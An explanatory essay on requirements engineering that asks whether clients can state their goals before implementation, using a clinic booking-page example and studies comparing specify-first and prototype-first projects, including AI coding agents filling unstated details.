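# Can people state their goals before implementation reveals what they wanted?

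## What does it mean to know a goal before the work begins?

Anyone who has work done by somebody else must say what they want from it. In software engineering, this step is called requirements engineering, and it involves finding out what a customer needs from a program, writing it down, and updating the document when the needs change. *Enduring and volatile requirements* (Sommerville, 2008) treats such change as inevitable, both during development and after a system goes into service. Whether the customer could have stated the later needs at the start depends on where each change came from.

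*Intent* is what a person wants from a piece of work, whether or not they have put it into words. A *requirement* is a condition the finished work must meet to satisfy that person. A *specification* is a written statement of requirements that someone else can build from. *Implementation* is both the process of building the work and the working result.

*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) uses a small example to show that a goal can involve events the software cannot detect. A zoo needs software to control the lock on a coin-operated turnstile. It wants nobody to enter without paying, and anybody who has paid to be allowed in. The software receives a signal when a coin drops and when someone pushes the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the barrier, but it receives no signal when a visitor has got inside. The programmer therefore has to rely on facts about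 turnstiles. Every visitor must push before entering, the next visitor cannot push until the last one is through, and a locked barrier does not move. From these facts the programmer can work out a rule for locking and unlocking that keeps entries from exceeding payments.

Jackson and Zave reserve the word "specification" for rules of that kind, which describe only how the machine behaves where it meets the world. Jackson (1997), *The meaning of requirements*, requires that the implementer be able to build from the specification without knowing anything more about the surroundings. This test is demanding because the implementer has to guess whatever the customer knows about the surroundings but leaves out.

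AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps, now do a lot of this guessing. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the best model in March could complete about half of software tasks that would take a human expert roughly 12 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models were improving rapidly and that the improvement was becoming harder to measure. An agent doing a job that would take an expert more than a working day settles many details before anyone checks its work. This matters for everyday delegation and for those AI alignment proposals that rely on people stating their intent.

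### A booking page for a clinic

Suppose the owner of a small clinic asks an agent for an online booking page, so that patients can book and cancel without phoning. She gets a working page the next morning. Over the following weeks she asks for four changes.

The page lets patients book on Sundays, but the clinic has never opened on a Sunday. This is a *communication gap* because she had the requirement in mind but forgot to state it.

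Then she sees a patient cancel a ten o'clock appointment at nine, too late to give the slot to anyone else, and she asks for a rule that patients must cancel at least 24 hours ahead. When she wrote her request, she cared about late cancellations but had no view about notice periods, because nothing had required her to decide on one. This is *discovery*, in which a person doesn't settle a requirement until a concrete case or result raises the question.

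Her request for a waiting list arose differently, through *influence*, meaning that the result changed what she wants. The agent had added a "join the waiting list" button to one fully booked day as an extra. She hadn't been looking for one, but she likes it and wants it on every day of the calendar. If the page had offered text alerts about free slots instead, she might now be asking for more of those.

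Finally, a new privacy rule comes into force, and the page must ask patients for consent before it stores the reason for their visit. This requirement comes from a change in the world, not from anything she remembered or learned by seeing the page.

A better first conversation would have caught the Sunday closing. It might have caught the 24-hour rule, if someone had thought to describe a late cancellation and ask what should happen. It could not have caught the wish for a waiting list, because she did not want one yet, and it would have caught the privacy rule only if someone there had foreseen the legislation.

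### Why the four requests look alike afterwards

A log of changes to the clinic's page would have four lines: block Sundays, require 24 hours' notice, extend the waiting list, ask for consent. The owner requested all four after the first version, and none was in her original request. A reader couldn't tell from the log which ones she had forgotten and which she had never considered. The same is true of session records, the saved exchanges between a user and a coding agent.

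Researchers who study real change logs have run into this problem. In *Analysis of Requirements Volatility during Software Development Life Cycle*, Nurmuliani, Zowghi and Fowell (2004) collected 78 change requests from one release of a large software product, 42 of them about requirements. The request forms gave little information about reasons, so the researchers checked them against other project documents and interviewed managers. Even then, their "missing requirements" category included both requirements that nobody had captured at the outset and those that came to light after detailed design analysis. The Sunday closing and the 24-hour rule would both fall into this category.

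Other studies also find a mix of causes. *Causes of Requirement Change* (2013) lists forgotten requirements, misunderstandings and new legislation among the reasons for a change request. *Requirements Volatility in Software Architecture Design* (2026) reports on a single company, where the causes included vague descriptions of planned work and poor communication with customers, as well as customers' changing needs and a shifting market. *The State-of-Practice in Requirements Elicitation* (2021) draws on interviews with people at 12 companies, half of whom named changing needs as a difficulty. Most of the changes came from stakeholders who had changed their minds, but that description can cover different causes. The clinic owner could say she had changed her mind about the 24-hour rule or the waiting list, and she might well say the same about the Sunday closing if she were embarrassed at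 having forgotten it.

So the evidence has to come from outside the log. The privacy rule is easy to check because laws are dated. For the Sunday closing, the evidence is in the owner's past: the sign on the door, the answering-machine message, and years of blank Sundays in the paper diary. If someone had asked her on the first day which days the clinic opened, she would have answered correctly at once.

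The 24-hour rule has no such past. Old diaries might show her charging one late canceller and forgiving the next. Arriving at much the same rule by different routes would favour discovery. If she wants notice after hearing a late cancellation described, and also after using a quite different booking page, then no particular page gave her the idea. If the pages are influencing what owners want, owners who see a waiting list will ask for waiting lists, and similar owners who see text alerts will ask for text alerts. Testing for that takes a group of owners, because each owner can see only one of the pages first.

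Asking users whether they had a goal before the work began is of limited use when an AI system made suggestions along the way. In *How Systems Treat Intent*, a review of 198 papers on systems in which people and AI create things together, Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026) warn that users may come to believe, after repeated suggestions, that a system's idea was their own (an "induced" intent). They also found that systems seldom record who contributed what, so there is usually nothing to check a user's memory against.

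A single request can also have more than one source. The owner may have discovered that she wanted some notice period and then picked 24 hours from a menu of 12, 24 and 48. Empty slots may have long annoyed her, in which case she already had the aim and took only the idea of a waiting list from the page.

### Purpose and detailed requirements

On the first day, the clinic owner could have explained that the page was meant to let patients book without phoning. None of her four later requests contradicts that purpose. But at that point she could not have listed every condition the page had to meet. A person may be able to state a goal's purpose without being able to state all its requirements.

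The list does not follow from the purpose. Patients can book without phoning whether or not the page has a 24-hour rule. The philosopher Michael Bratman, on whom Ram and colleagues draw, calls intentions partial because a person can commit to an end and leave many details of the plan for later. The difference between purpose and list is greater for systems that stay in use for years. One interviewee in *The State-of-Practice in Requirements Elicitation* was setting requirements for a system that would be on the market for 10 to 15 years, and found it very hard to get an answer about what the business would look like by then. A purpose might well last that long, but a detailed list probably would not.

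The zoo's turnstile shows how soon a simple goal needs more detail. "People should pay to get in" doesn't settle whether each payment must come immediately before an entry. Jackson and Zave have their imaginary customer decide that it need not, because a teacher with a class wants to pay for all the children first. A real zoo manager could sincerely want people to pay without ever having thought about school parties.

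Broad purposes are also difficult because they exist at several levels. Jackson and Zave ask whether the requirement is about a turnstile, admitting visitors, the zoo's profits, or the profits of the company that owns the zoo. If it is about profits, the developers might recommend free entry or selling the land. Jackson and Zave propose writing down at the start exactly which events in the world the requirement concerns. This defines the document's subject but doesn't settle what the customer has yet to decide. People may also revise a purpose they have stated. If the clinic's older patients stopped coming, the owner might conclude that she had wanted a full appointment book all along, and that fewer phone calls had only seemed like the way to get it.

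### A taxonomy of unspecified details

Ram and colleagues offer the most careful recent vocabulary for describing what a request leaves out. They searched eleven publication venues in human-computer interaction for papers from January 2016 to August 2026, screened 1,352 records, and kept those that described systems for open-ended work such as writing, coding and design. They then classified how each system treats the user's intent under six headings. The most relevant heading here, "Gap", covers what a system's design assumes about details the user has not specified.

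A detail is *underconstrained* if any reasonable choice would satisfy the user. For example, the clinic's owner may be happy with whatever shade the booking button turns out to be. A detail is *underexpressed* if the user has a specific answer in mind but hasn't conveyed it. It is *indeterminate* if the user has no answer yet but isn't indifferent. Shown alternatives, the user would accept some and reject others, and would form the missing condition in the process.

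| At the clinic | Case | Place in the taxonomy | How systems commonly handle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shade of the button | No later request | Gap: underconstrained | Fill in a default that the user can edit |
| Sunday closing | Communication gap | Gap: underexpressed | Propose a reading for the user to confirm or correct |
| 24-hour rule | Discovery | Gap: indeterminate | Generate candidates, or ask open-ended questions |
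| Waiting list | Influence | Provenance: co-authored | Offer options and build on the user's choice |
| Privacy rule | Changed world | None | None |

The underexpressed category covers somewhat more than forgetting. One of its examples is a parent who sets up a camera to send an alert when a toddler is "getting into mischief". The parent may know exactly what counts as mischief but be unable to state the criteria. An observer would find this hard to distinguish from discovery, since in both cases the parent reacts to examples instead of giving a rule. The two differ in whether the parent's verdicts were fixed before the examples appeared.

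Influence fits less neatly. It falls under a separate heading, "Provenance", which records whether the user, the system or both determined the intent that the system acts on. Ram and colleagues say explicitly that this heading does not describe how the user's own attitudes arose. Still, they describe systems that offer options and let the user select, and they hold that different options would have produced a different intent. Most of the systems they studied that steer users in this way also generate candidates for users who have not made up their minds. Generating candidates can therefore plant a preference as well as help an undecided person discover one. But their claim that different options would have produced a different intent may be too strong as a general rule. If the clinic owner would have insisted on notice whatever page she saw, the options affected little beyond when she settled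 the matter and perhaps the exact number of hours.

The taxonomy doesn't cover the privacy rule, because it describes intent within an interaction and leaves out events beyond it. Sommerville's older classification, which builds on 1993 work by Harker and others, covers such events but has no class for the Sunday closing. His "mutable" requirements change because the organisation's environment changes, as when new funding arrangements oblige a hospital to collect different treatment information. His "emergent" requirements appear as the customer's understanding develops, which is close to discovery. His "consequential" requirements result from introducing the system, which opens up new ways of working. These are close to influence, though the system may have altered the customer's circumstances as well as their wishes. The Sunday closing doesn't fit because Sommerville was classifying requirements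 that change, and only the written version of this one changed.

Ram and colleagues found that a large share of the systems they collected were designed for indeterminate or underconstrained details, so many designers expect users who have not settled everything. These designers mostly take the broad outcome as given and work out the particulars. Almost none of the systems separates a tentative wish from a firm commitment, so nearly all would treat "perhaps a waiting list" and "we are closed on Sundays" the same way. Ram and colleagues classified the assumptions behind each design because a paper describing a system does not show what its users had in mind. Their findings therefore reflect designers' expectations, which are weak evidence of how often real users arrive undecided.

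## Why would building something reveal what was wanted?

Long before AI systems wrote code, software engineers expected clients to arrive undecided. From the early 1980s, they offered several explanations for why building a system reveals requirements that nobody stated at the start. Some imply only that a better conversation beforehand would have helped, while others, if correct, imply that there are limits to what any such conversation could achieve.

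### What the available parts can and can't do

*On the Inevitable Intertwining of Specification and Implementation* (Swartout and Balzer, 1982) attacked the advice that programmers should finish the specification before starting the implementation. One of its arguments is that the available technology may be unable to do what the specification demands. A stack, for example, is a store from which the last item added is the first removed. Its specification need not limit how many items it holds, but a stack built from an array, a block of memory with a fixed size, can fill up. Somebody then has to decide how large it should be and what happens to an item that doesn't fit.

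They also argued that implementation choices suggest additions to the specification. A programmer writing the search command for a text editor may already have a pattern-matching routine. If the routine accepts wild cards, symbols that stand for any character, the search command can accept them too with almost no extra work. Wild cards then go into the specification, although nobody had asked for them.

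Their longer example, the package-router problem, concerns a machine that sorts packages. The packages slide down a branching set of pipes, and switches at the branches steer each one towards its bin. The obvious requirement is that every package should reach the right bin. But packages slide at unpredictable speeds, and a switch can't safely move while a package is inside it, so a package that catches up with the one ahead may follow it down the wrong pipe. The customer now has to say which failures are acceptable. In this case, a stray package may land in any bin as long as it doesn't send others astray, and the machine must report where it went and where it should have gone.

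All of this requires knowing how the program will work, which customers rarely do, but it doesn't require a running program. An engineer who knows that arrays fill up and that packages bunch together can raise both questions on the first day. The stack's limit and the stray packages count as discovery if the customer had no view on them until an engineer asked. The wild cards look more like influence, since a different routine would have suggested a different feature.

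*Spiral Development* (Boehm, 2000) describes a much more expensive case from the contractor TRW. In the early 1980s, a government organisation hired TRW to build an information system for more than a thousand users. Relying largely on surveys of users' needs, the two parties wrote a response time of under one second into the contract. After 2,000 pages of requirements had been written, the software architects found that only a highly customised design with more than 25 minicomputers could respond that fast, at a cost of nearly $100 million. The customer and TRW then built a prototype of the user interface with some representative functions. The prototype showed that a four-second response would satisfy users 90 percent of the time. A system with that response time would cost $30 million.

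The architects worked out the price on paper, but they could not have worked out users' tolerance for waiting that way, because the surveys had given a much stricter limit than users turned out to need. This is hard to describe as a communication gap, because the users had stated a requirement and it didn't match how they reacted in the trial. Still, the trial only had to make people wait, so a mock-up with an artificial delay would probably have worked as well.

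### Parnas and Clements on faking a rational process

Parnas and Clements (1986), in *A Rational Design Process*, start from an ideal in which programmers derive a program from its requirements as mathematicians derive theorems from axioms. They give seven reasons why no project will ever work this way:

1. The people who commission software don't know exactly what they want and can't tell designers everything they do know.
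2. Many other facts that the design depends on emerge only during implementation, and some of them force designers to backtrack.
3. Even with all the facts, nobody can take in so many details at once.
4. Outside events change the project.
5. People make mistakes.
6. Designers bring favourite ideas with them, whether or not the requirements call for them.
7. Organisations press designers to reuse software written for something else.

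Only the first of Parnas and Clements's reasons is about the client's wants, and it combines two problems. Clients who don't know what they want may discover it during the project, but clients who can't tell developers everything they know have a communication problem. Parnas and Clements don't estimate how much trouble each causes. Most of their other reasons would apply even to a client with a perfect list of requirements, so backtracking in software projects is poor evidence that clients don't know their goals.

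Parnas and Clements advise designers to fake an ideal, rational process by writing the documents it would have produced, starting with the requirements, and marking any missing information where it belongs. When something changes later, designers should revise every affected document as if the change had been part of the original design. They should also record the alternatives they rejected and why. Parnas and Clements compare these documents to published mathematical proofs, which are usually far tidier than the first versions. Readers want to understand the program and don't need to relive its history. Trying to follow the ideal process also helps the designers, because looking for facts early reduces backtracking, even if they can't find them all.

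As a side effect, a specification written this way, like the log of changes to the clinic's page, can't show what anyone knew at the start. Only the notes on rejected alternatives might show that.

### Questions the client hasn't met

Brooks (1986) argued in *No Silver Bullet* that specifying, designing and testing a program's conceptual construct is harder than turning it into code. The conceptual construct is the interlocking data, relationships, algorithms and functions that stay the same in any programming language. Even a perfect proof that a program meets its specification does not show that the specification is good, and Brooks held that much of the work of building a program is debugging the specification.

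In "No Silver Bullet", Fred Brooks argued that clients don't know what they want, usually don't know which questions need answers, and have almost never thought about the problem in enough detail. He also asserted that no client can completely and correctly specify a modern software product before building and trying some versions of it.

Brooks argues that software is harder to picture than a building. A floor plan lets an architect's client notice a missing door, but no single drawing shows what a piece of software will do over time. He claimed that complete specification is impossible, but this argument shows only that it is difficult. Anything that helps a client picture the behaviour, such as acting out a patient's visit to the booking page, should reveal some of what building the software would. Prototypes, as Brooks describes them, typically perform the main tasks but skip the exceptions,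 so a clinic owner could try one for an hour without encountering a late cancellation.

In *A Spiral Model of Software Development and Enhancement* (1988), Boehm recommended building in increments for users who say they can't describe what they want, "but I'll know it when I see it." He later gave the example of people choosing a screen layout for a new decision-support system. As with the parent who recognises a toddler's mischief but can't define it, these users may already know what they want and be unable to describe it, or they may discover it only when they see it.

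Watts Humphrey, a former director of programming at IBM, stated as a principle in his 1995 textbook that nobody will completely know the requirements for a new software system until its users have used it (quoted in the blog post *Humphrey's Requirements Uncertainty Principle*, 2010). He gave three reasons in a 2003 column, reprinted in *The Watts New?* (Humphrey, 2009). Users can describe how they work now but can't picture how they would work with a new product. Few of them understand which parts of their job are essential and which are just their current way of doing it. The product also changes the users' surroundings, sometimes so much that the original requirements no longer apply.

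The last of these is the best argument for needing a working system, because the requirement concerns a situation that doesn't exist until people use the product. When the clinic took bookings by phone, nobody could book while it was closed. Once the booking page is running, a patient can book at midnight for eight the next morning, so the owner needs a rule about how late patients can book. She might have foreseen that problem, but predicting everything her patients will do with the page is harder.

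One of Humphrey's own stories is evidence against this view. IBM's customer support staff sometimes wrote programs to solve urgent problems for the firms they looked after, and IBM adopted a few of these as products. Within a few years, these products had the highest customer satisfaction ratings in IBM's range, well above programs from its laboratories. Humphrey explains that the support staff knew the users' work intimately and didn't have to guess. If so, people in customers' offices already knew much of what the laboratories didn't, which would be a communication gap. The comparison isn't a fair test, though, because IBM presumably chose good programs to adopt.

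### Knowledge that people use but can't state

*Tacit knowledge* is knowledge that a person acts on without being able to put it fully into words. As the philosopher Michael Polanyi put it, we know more than we can tell. ACCU's *Why do requirements change?* gives an example from inside an organisation. Every new recruit hears how Old Joe flooded the basement, and so learns to be careful with the basement and the water supply. No one would think to put the story in a requirements document.

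*Knowns and Unknowns* (2023) reports on maritime surveyors whose software had failed them. The surveyors believed it failed because their work was too complex to describe fully to developers. They couldn't turn their needs into software requirements. Both they and the developers thought developers should watch surveys, and even a few days of observation yielded insights that the surveyors would have struggled to put into words.

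Tacit knowledge of this kind is a stubborn communication gap. An experienced surveyor could judge what works on board before the software existed. Asking again won't draw out that judgement, but watching the surveyor work may, and that can happen before anyone writes code. So the existence of tacit knowledge doesn't by itself show that people discover their requirements through implementation.

Building also helps even when people could easily say what they want, because it is easier to recognise a fault than to list possible faults in advance. The clinic owner can look at the finished calendar and see an open Sunday, whereas listing that fault beforehand would require her to think of Sundays unprompted, among everything else a booking page might get wrong.

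Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, measured a similar difference for personal decisions. In three studies, people who listed their objectives for an important decision left out nearly half of those they later identified as relevant. They rated the missing objectives almost as important as the ones they had listed. A case study of strategic decisions at a high-tech firm gave the same result. People in these studies recognized the missing objectives without building anything, so the prompt they needed doesn't have to be an implementation.

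A follow-up study, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010), found that people produced more objectives, of no lower quality, when researchers showed them only the names of categories, or challenged them to do better and warned them that important objectives were missing. Neither prompt supplied the objectives, which makes it less likely that people's "missing" objectives can be fully explained by their willingness to agree to plausible suggestions. But some of the objectives people produced may have been new to them, so the result doesn't show that they had every objective in mind all along.

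### How many booking pages satisfy the brief?

The clinic page shows how much a brief can leave open. Suppose twelve yes-or-no behaviours describe a booking page completely, so that 2¹² = 4,096 pages are possible. The owner's brief settles five behaviours: patients can book, cancel and choose a practitioner online, they receive a confirmation by email, and they don't pay online. Seven behaviours remain open, so 2⁷ = 128 pages satisfy the brief.

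| Behaviour left open | The owner's view | What brings it out |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts Sunday bookings | Rejects it | First look at the calendar |
| Shows patients' names in booked slots | Rejects it | First look at the calendar |
| Accepts cancellations with under 24 hours' notice | Rejects it | A slot that stays empty |
| Lets a patient book two slots at the same hour | Rejects it | The first patient who does so |
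| Offers a waiting list | Content without one until she sees one | Seeing one |
| Lists practitioners alphabetically | Doesn't mind | Nothing |
| Starts the week on Monday | Doesn't mind | Nothing |

She would reject 96 of the 128 on sight, because they accept Sunday bookings, show patients' names, or both. She would reject 24 of the remaining 32 after some weeks of use, because they allow late cancellations or double bookings. She would have been happy with any of the last eight pages on the first day, but after seeing a waiting list she would prefer the four that have one.

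When a fault appears doesn't show which kind of gap caused it. The double booking may take weeks to show up, but it comes from a communication gap, because she would have immediately said no if someone had asked her on the first day whether a patient could be in two appointments at once. Late cancellations also take weeks to show up, but she had no notice period in mind.

A longer brief helps up to a point. If she adds "closed on Sundays" and "hide patients' names", 32 pages remain and she won't reject any of them on sight. If she then adds the order of the practitioners and the first day of the week, only eight pages remain and the brief looks far more thorough. But she would still come to reject six of the eight, the same three-quarters as before, because she added only details she had thought of, and the two that would cause trouble weren't among them.

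The list of twelve behaviours also makes her brief seem more complete than it is, because only someone who already knows what to ask could draw up the list. If someone thinks of a thirteenth question, the number of pages that satisfy her brief doubles to 256, even though the brief hasn't changed.

All four of her objections are to things the page shouldn't do, and prohibitions may be especially easy to leave out. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) mentions a software repository whose seven requirements contained 35 statements of what the system shall do and four of what it shall not. The count is only suggestive, since it comes from one repository and was given as an example of consistent wording.

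Humphrey made a similar calculation about programmers. A large product involves hundreds to thousands of minor decisions, and programmers who don't know the right answer usually guess. If each guess has an even chance of being right, the odds of getting 100 right are about one in 10³⁰. The real odds are better, because users don't care about many of the decisions and a competent programmer or coding agent doesn't choose at random. Almost any would know not to publish patients' names, but they couldn't infer from skill alone that this clinic closes on Sundays.

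### What careful thought can find

Careful thought sometimes exposes a gap that building does not. In *Formal Modeling in a Commercial Setting*, researchers translated the telecoms company Nortel's written specifications for some voice services into a formal model, which forces the writer to define behaviour precisely. They found errors, mostly vague or missing information, that a series of inspections by Nortel's engineers had missed. For instance, the specification for checking a caller's password did not specify whether the caller could interrupt the recorded prompts. One of the problems was already in the software, and Nortel's official testing had not caught it because the engineers had derived their test cases from the same incomplete specification.

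The formal notation may not be the only reason the gap was found. The researchers spent about as much time understanding the text and asking engineers for clarification as on modelling, and Berry and Wing have suggested that much of the benefit of such methods comes from going over a problem a second time. Either way, the gap had stayed hidden even though a working system existed. An implementation exposes a missing requirement only when somebody encounters the relevant case and notices the problem.

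Review by people who know the work can have a similar effect. At IBM, Humphrey insisted that a dozen expert users spend two days going through the design of a large product. The managers agreed to half a dozen changes and accepted that the product would have been unusable without them.

Requirements that turn up late can look like discoveries even when the team could have found them earlier. In *RD is Unstoppable*, Berry, Czarnecki and colleagues (2010) observe that people call any requirement that appears after the specification is finished "creep", even when the team may have missed it only because it stopped looking too soon. They accept that software in use always generates new requirements, and they recommend iterative methods for those. But they argue that the search need not go on forever once a team has chosen what the software will cover.

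Other evidence suggests that talking can help people discover what they want as well as recall it. *Designing as Construction of Representations* (2007) describes work by Carroll and colleagues, who watched a client's requirements change radically over a series of sessions in which the participants designed a system together. They thought that qualitatively different requirements had emerged as the design developed, not that the client was correcting early mistakes or adding detail.

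*When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti, 2026) describes the recent case that is hardest to reconcile with the view that people can work out what they want by thought alone. A university teacher used an AI coding assistant to build an exam-grading system. She was the developer, the user and the expert on grading, so there was no client whose wishes a programmer could misunderstand. On the third day, the assistant produced a report for students to use in grade-review meetings. The report met its specification and passed its tests, but it was still wrong, because she had specified checkboxes for each grading criterion and the students needed feedback they could read. It took two revisions to produce that feedback.

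Weber and colleagues conclude that the requirement was tacit and became clear only through use. But she might have spotted the problem beforehand if she had imagined a student trying to learn something from a column of ticks. She didn't try this, so the incident can't settle the question. Four other features also passed their tests and failed in use, but those failures revealed nothing new about what she wanted. Their specifications were right, but the tests had used stand-ins for the browser and the language model.

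Weber and colleagues' economic argument is more persuasive than the claim that use was necessary to discover the requirement. Each new version of the report took minutes, so building one and reacting to it was faster than working out the requirement in advance. Building can therefore be the sensible way to find a requirement even when thought would eventually have found it. Weber and colleagues warn that building may save less time when other people have to evaluate each version. Their developer could judge each version herself, whereas the clinic owner would have to wait for a patient to cancel at nine.

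## Do software projects go better when requirements are written first?

Writing requirements first should leave a team with less to redo than building straight away if clients can work out what they want by thinking carefully, but building early should work better if clients find out only by using something. Software engineers have argued about this for decades with little data. In *Specify First or Build First?*, a survey that grew out of a 2004 term paper, Kwan and Berry found only a few relevant studies and knew of no other survey.

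Studies that compare software projects with and without requirements written first are rare because a fair comparison needs many teams to do the same job, and nobody will pay for that unless the job is tiny. Programmers also differ so much that small comparisons are unreliable. In a 1965 experiment on two ways of working with a computer, one programmer was 28 times more effective than another with equal experience, and differences like that hid any difference between the methods.

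### Student teams in Los Angeles and Aalborg

*Prototyping Versus Specifying* (Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt, 1984) reported an experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which seven teams of two or three students wrote the same program in ten weeks. The program was an interactive version of COCOMO, Boehm's model for estimating the cost of software projects. Four teams had to present a requirements specification in the third week and a design specification in the sixth. The other three wrote neither but had to demonstrate a prototype in the fifth week. Every team got feedback on what it presented.

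The prototyping teams used 45 percent fewer hours than the specifying teams, and their programs were 40 percent shorter. The experimenters tried every program and scored it from 0 to 10 on four qualities. The specifying teams' programs did more and crashed less, while the prototyping teams' programs were easier to use and to learn. The four average scores add up to almost the same total, 18.17 for specifying and 18.23 for prototyping.

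*Prototyping and Specifying* (Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage, 1995) describes a 1990 follow-up at Aalborg University in Denmark. Two teams built the same program using a mixture of specifying and prototyping, following Boehm's spiral model. In each cycle, a team identifies the project's biggest risks, then writes a specification or builds a prototype, whichever will help resolve them.

| Average per team | Specifying (4 teams) | Prototyping (3 teams) | Mixed, Aalborg (2 teams) |
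|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3,391 | 2,064 | 4,786 |
| Person-hours | 584 | 325 | 743 |
| Functionality | 6.08 | 4.78 | 7.17 |
| Robustness | 5.13 | 3.89 | 7.84 |
| Ease of use | 3.25 | 4.67 | 7.00 |
| Ease of learning | 3.71 | 4.89 | 6.00 |

All three groups wrote about six lines an hour, so the prototyping teams saved time mainly by writing less. These teams seem to have had a better idea of how much work each feature would take. According to Kwan and Berry, a specifying team would respond to a proposed feature with "Sure, that's just another sentence in the spec", while a prototyping team would promise to add it if there was time. Building early had the benefit of teaching the teams how much work a requirement involved, but it didn't teach them whether anybody wanted it.

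The 45 percent figure probably overstates the effect of the method. The specifying teams had eleven members in total and the prototyping teams had seven, so the specifying students averaged about 212 hours each and the prototyping students about 139, a difference of roughly a third. The prototyping students also had more programming experience, averaging 53 months against 36.

Boehm's textbook supplied the formulas and tables, so the teams had little left to discover about what the program was for. They did have to design the screens, commands and file handling themselves, and the user interface made up about two-thirds of the specifying teams' code and three-quarters of the prototyping teams'. The experiment therefore shows that building early can help people design an interface, where most advocates of prototyping would expect it to help. It provides much less evidence about programs whose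 rules are still undecided, such as the clinic's booking page.

The Aalborg teams scored highest on everything, but Mathiassen and colleagues warn against comparing the absolute numbers. The Aalborg students had graphical workstations and lighter course loads, and they had helped design the experiment. Two of the three graders also supervised the students. The pattern of the scores is more informative. Robustness was the prototyping teams' weakest point and the mixed teams' strongest, so writing some specifications early may make up for what prototyping tends to neglect.

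### Showing customers an early version

Alan MacCormack of Harvard Business School led two studies of commercial projects. *Developing Products on "Internet Time"* (MacCormack, Verganti and Iansiti, 2001) covered 29 finished projects at 17 internet software firms, including versions 3 and 4 of the Netscape and Microsoft web browsers. Project managers answered a questionnaire about the projects, and 14 people from magazines and websites that reviewed such software rated each product against its competitors at launch.

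The managers estimated that, on average, 41 percent of the final product's functionality existed when customers first saw a prototype, and 77 percent when customers first received a beta, an incomplete version that works well enough to use. Products that reached customers less finished ended up with higher ratings. A combined measure of the two milestones accounted for 36 percent of the variation in quality, more than twice as much as the measure of how early the team first got the parts working together. MacCormack and colleagues concluded that these firms understood the technology fairly well but didn't understand what customers needed from it.

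An early beta correlated more strongly with quality (0.64) than an early prototype did (0.42). Prototypes in this study were versions that couldn't function as a system, such as mock-ups of the screens. The difference fits Humphrey's view that users learn what they need by using a product, but with 29 projects it could easily be due to chance.

One firm volunteered data on two projects, one it considered a success and one it considered poorly executed. The first had closely followed its original specification. The second had changed continually as competitors launched new features, yet its product was rated higher and it used fewer resources for its complexity. This is a good argument against judging a project by how closely it follows its plan. It is weaker evidence that implementation revealed what people wanted, because much of what changed was the market. Even a perfect account of customers'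 wants on the first day would have gone out of date, as the clinic's did when the privacy rule came in.

*Trade-offs between Productivity and Quality in Selecting Software Development Practices* (MacCormack, Kemerer and colleagues, 2003) covers 29 other projects, all at Hewlett-Packard or its spin-off Agilent. This time the managers also estimated how complete the specifications were when coding began. The functional specification, which describes how the features work, was 55 percent complete on average. The design specification, which describes the program's internal structure, was only 20 percent complete.

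Teams with a more complete functional specification wrote more code per day, but their customers reported about as many defects as other teams' customers did. Teams that showed customers an early prototype wrote more code per day and had fewer defects. When MacCormack and colleagues analysed the practices together, the early prototype still had a benefit but the complete specification no longer did. In their model, a project that shows customers a prototype with 20 percent of the functionality, instead of 40 percent, can expect about 26 defect reports a month per million lines of code instead of 36, and can expect its programmers to write 26.5 lines a day instead of 18.1.

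They suggest that an early prototype gives a team the information it would otherwise get from a specification. This leaves open whether the customers already knew what they told the team or worked it out when they saw the prototype. Lines of code per day is also an odd measure of success here, since the UCLA prototyping teams' main achievement was writing a comparable program in far fewer lines.

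### Projects that specified first

Kwan and Berry reproduce a chart of 25 NASA projects, including the Hubble Space Telescope, that seems to strongly support preparation. The chart, based on a study by W. Gruhl at NASA headquarters, compares spending on studying the problem before development with the eventual cost overrun. At the extremes, spending 4 percent of the development cost on the study phase went with an overrun of as much as 165 percent, and spending 23 percent went with an overrun of as little as 20 percent.

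Kwan and Berry offer two explanations and suspect that both are true. More study may prevent expensive mistakes, and it may also produce a better estimate, which reduces the overrun without reducing the final cost. For example, a spacecraft that costs $200 million is 100 percent over an estimate of $100 million but only 25 percent over an estimate of $160 million.

Later evidence is less favourable. Several of the reviews covered in the National Research Council's *Controlling Cost Growth of NASA Earth and Space Science Missions* (2010) found no discernible correlation between a mission's cost performance and the share of its funds spent on formulation, the phase before development. The report also describes a possible link between lower cost growth and completing substantial work before the critical design review, when engineers approve the detailed design. Finishing the early work may therefore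 matter more than how much is spent on it.

The National Research Council also compared missions chosen by competition with missions that NASA had planned and assigned itself. The competitive missions, typically chosen after NASA had spent only 1 or 2 percent of their total cost, went over their initial budgets and reserves by an average of 25 percent, compared with 15 percent for the assigned missions. The larger overruns could reflect immature designs, but they could also reflect size, because the competitive missions were much smaller and small missions tended to have larger percentage overruns. Spacecraft budgets also depend on instruments and launch vehicles as well as on requirements, so an overrun is very indirect evidence that people didn't know what they wanted.

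The other cases in Kwan and Berry's survey are closer to the question. In one, Daniel Berry was the customer for WD-Pic, a drawing program that his student Lihua Ou wrote. She planned to spend two months of a ten-month project writing the requirements as a user's manual. Berry kept sending it back, and she spent 4.9 months on eleven versions. By then she thought she could no longer meet the schedule. But design, coding and testing took only 4.1 months, and she finished on time with an unplanned Windows version.

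Some of the revisions to the manual were extensive, which suggests that Ou had seriously misunderstood what Berry wanted. Writing the manual exposed those misunderstandings before she wrote any code. However, Berry had already used prototypes of WD-Pic by earlier students, which Kwan and Berry consider the main weakness of the case. He may have known what he wanted so precisely because he had seen the program built before. WD-Pic is therefore good evidence that writing a document can correct misunderstandings between a client and a developer, but it may even be evidence that people need prototypes to discover what they want.

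The power-plant project had no prototype. Arnis Daugulis led the analysts who specified a national power plant control system. Twice they finished a specification but there was no money to start building, so they used the delay to revise it. While writing the second version, they realised that a project based on the first would have been a "death march", with little hope of finishing in reasonable time. For the third version, they stopped assuming that the system had to be built from nothing and planned around software already in use at power plants abroad. The project stayed within budget but went live almost six months late, a delay that a member of the supplier's team blamed on management.

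Here people found serious faults in their own requirements by reviewing them, without running any software. But the only evidence that the first version was so bad is the analysts' judgement, since nobody tried to build it. The third version also drew on implementation experience, because other power plants had already tested the software.

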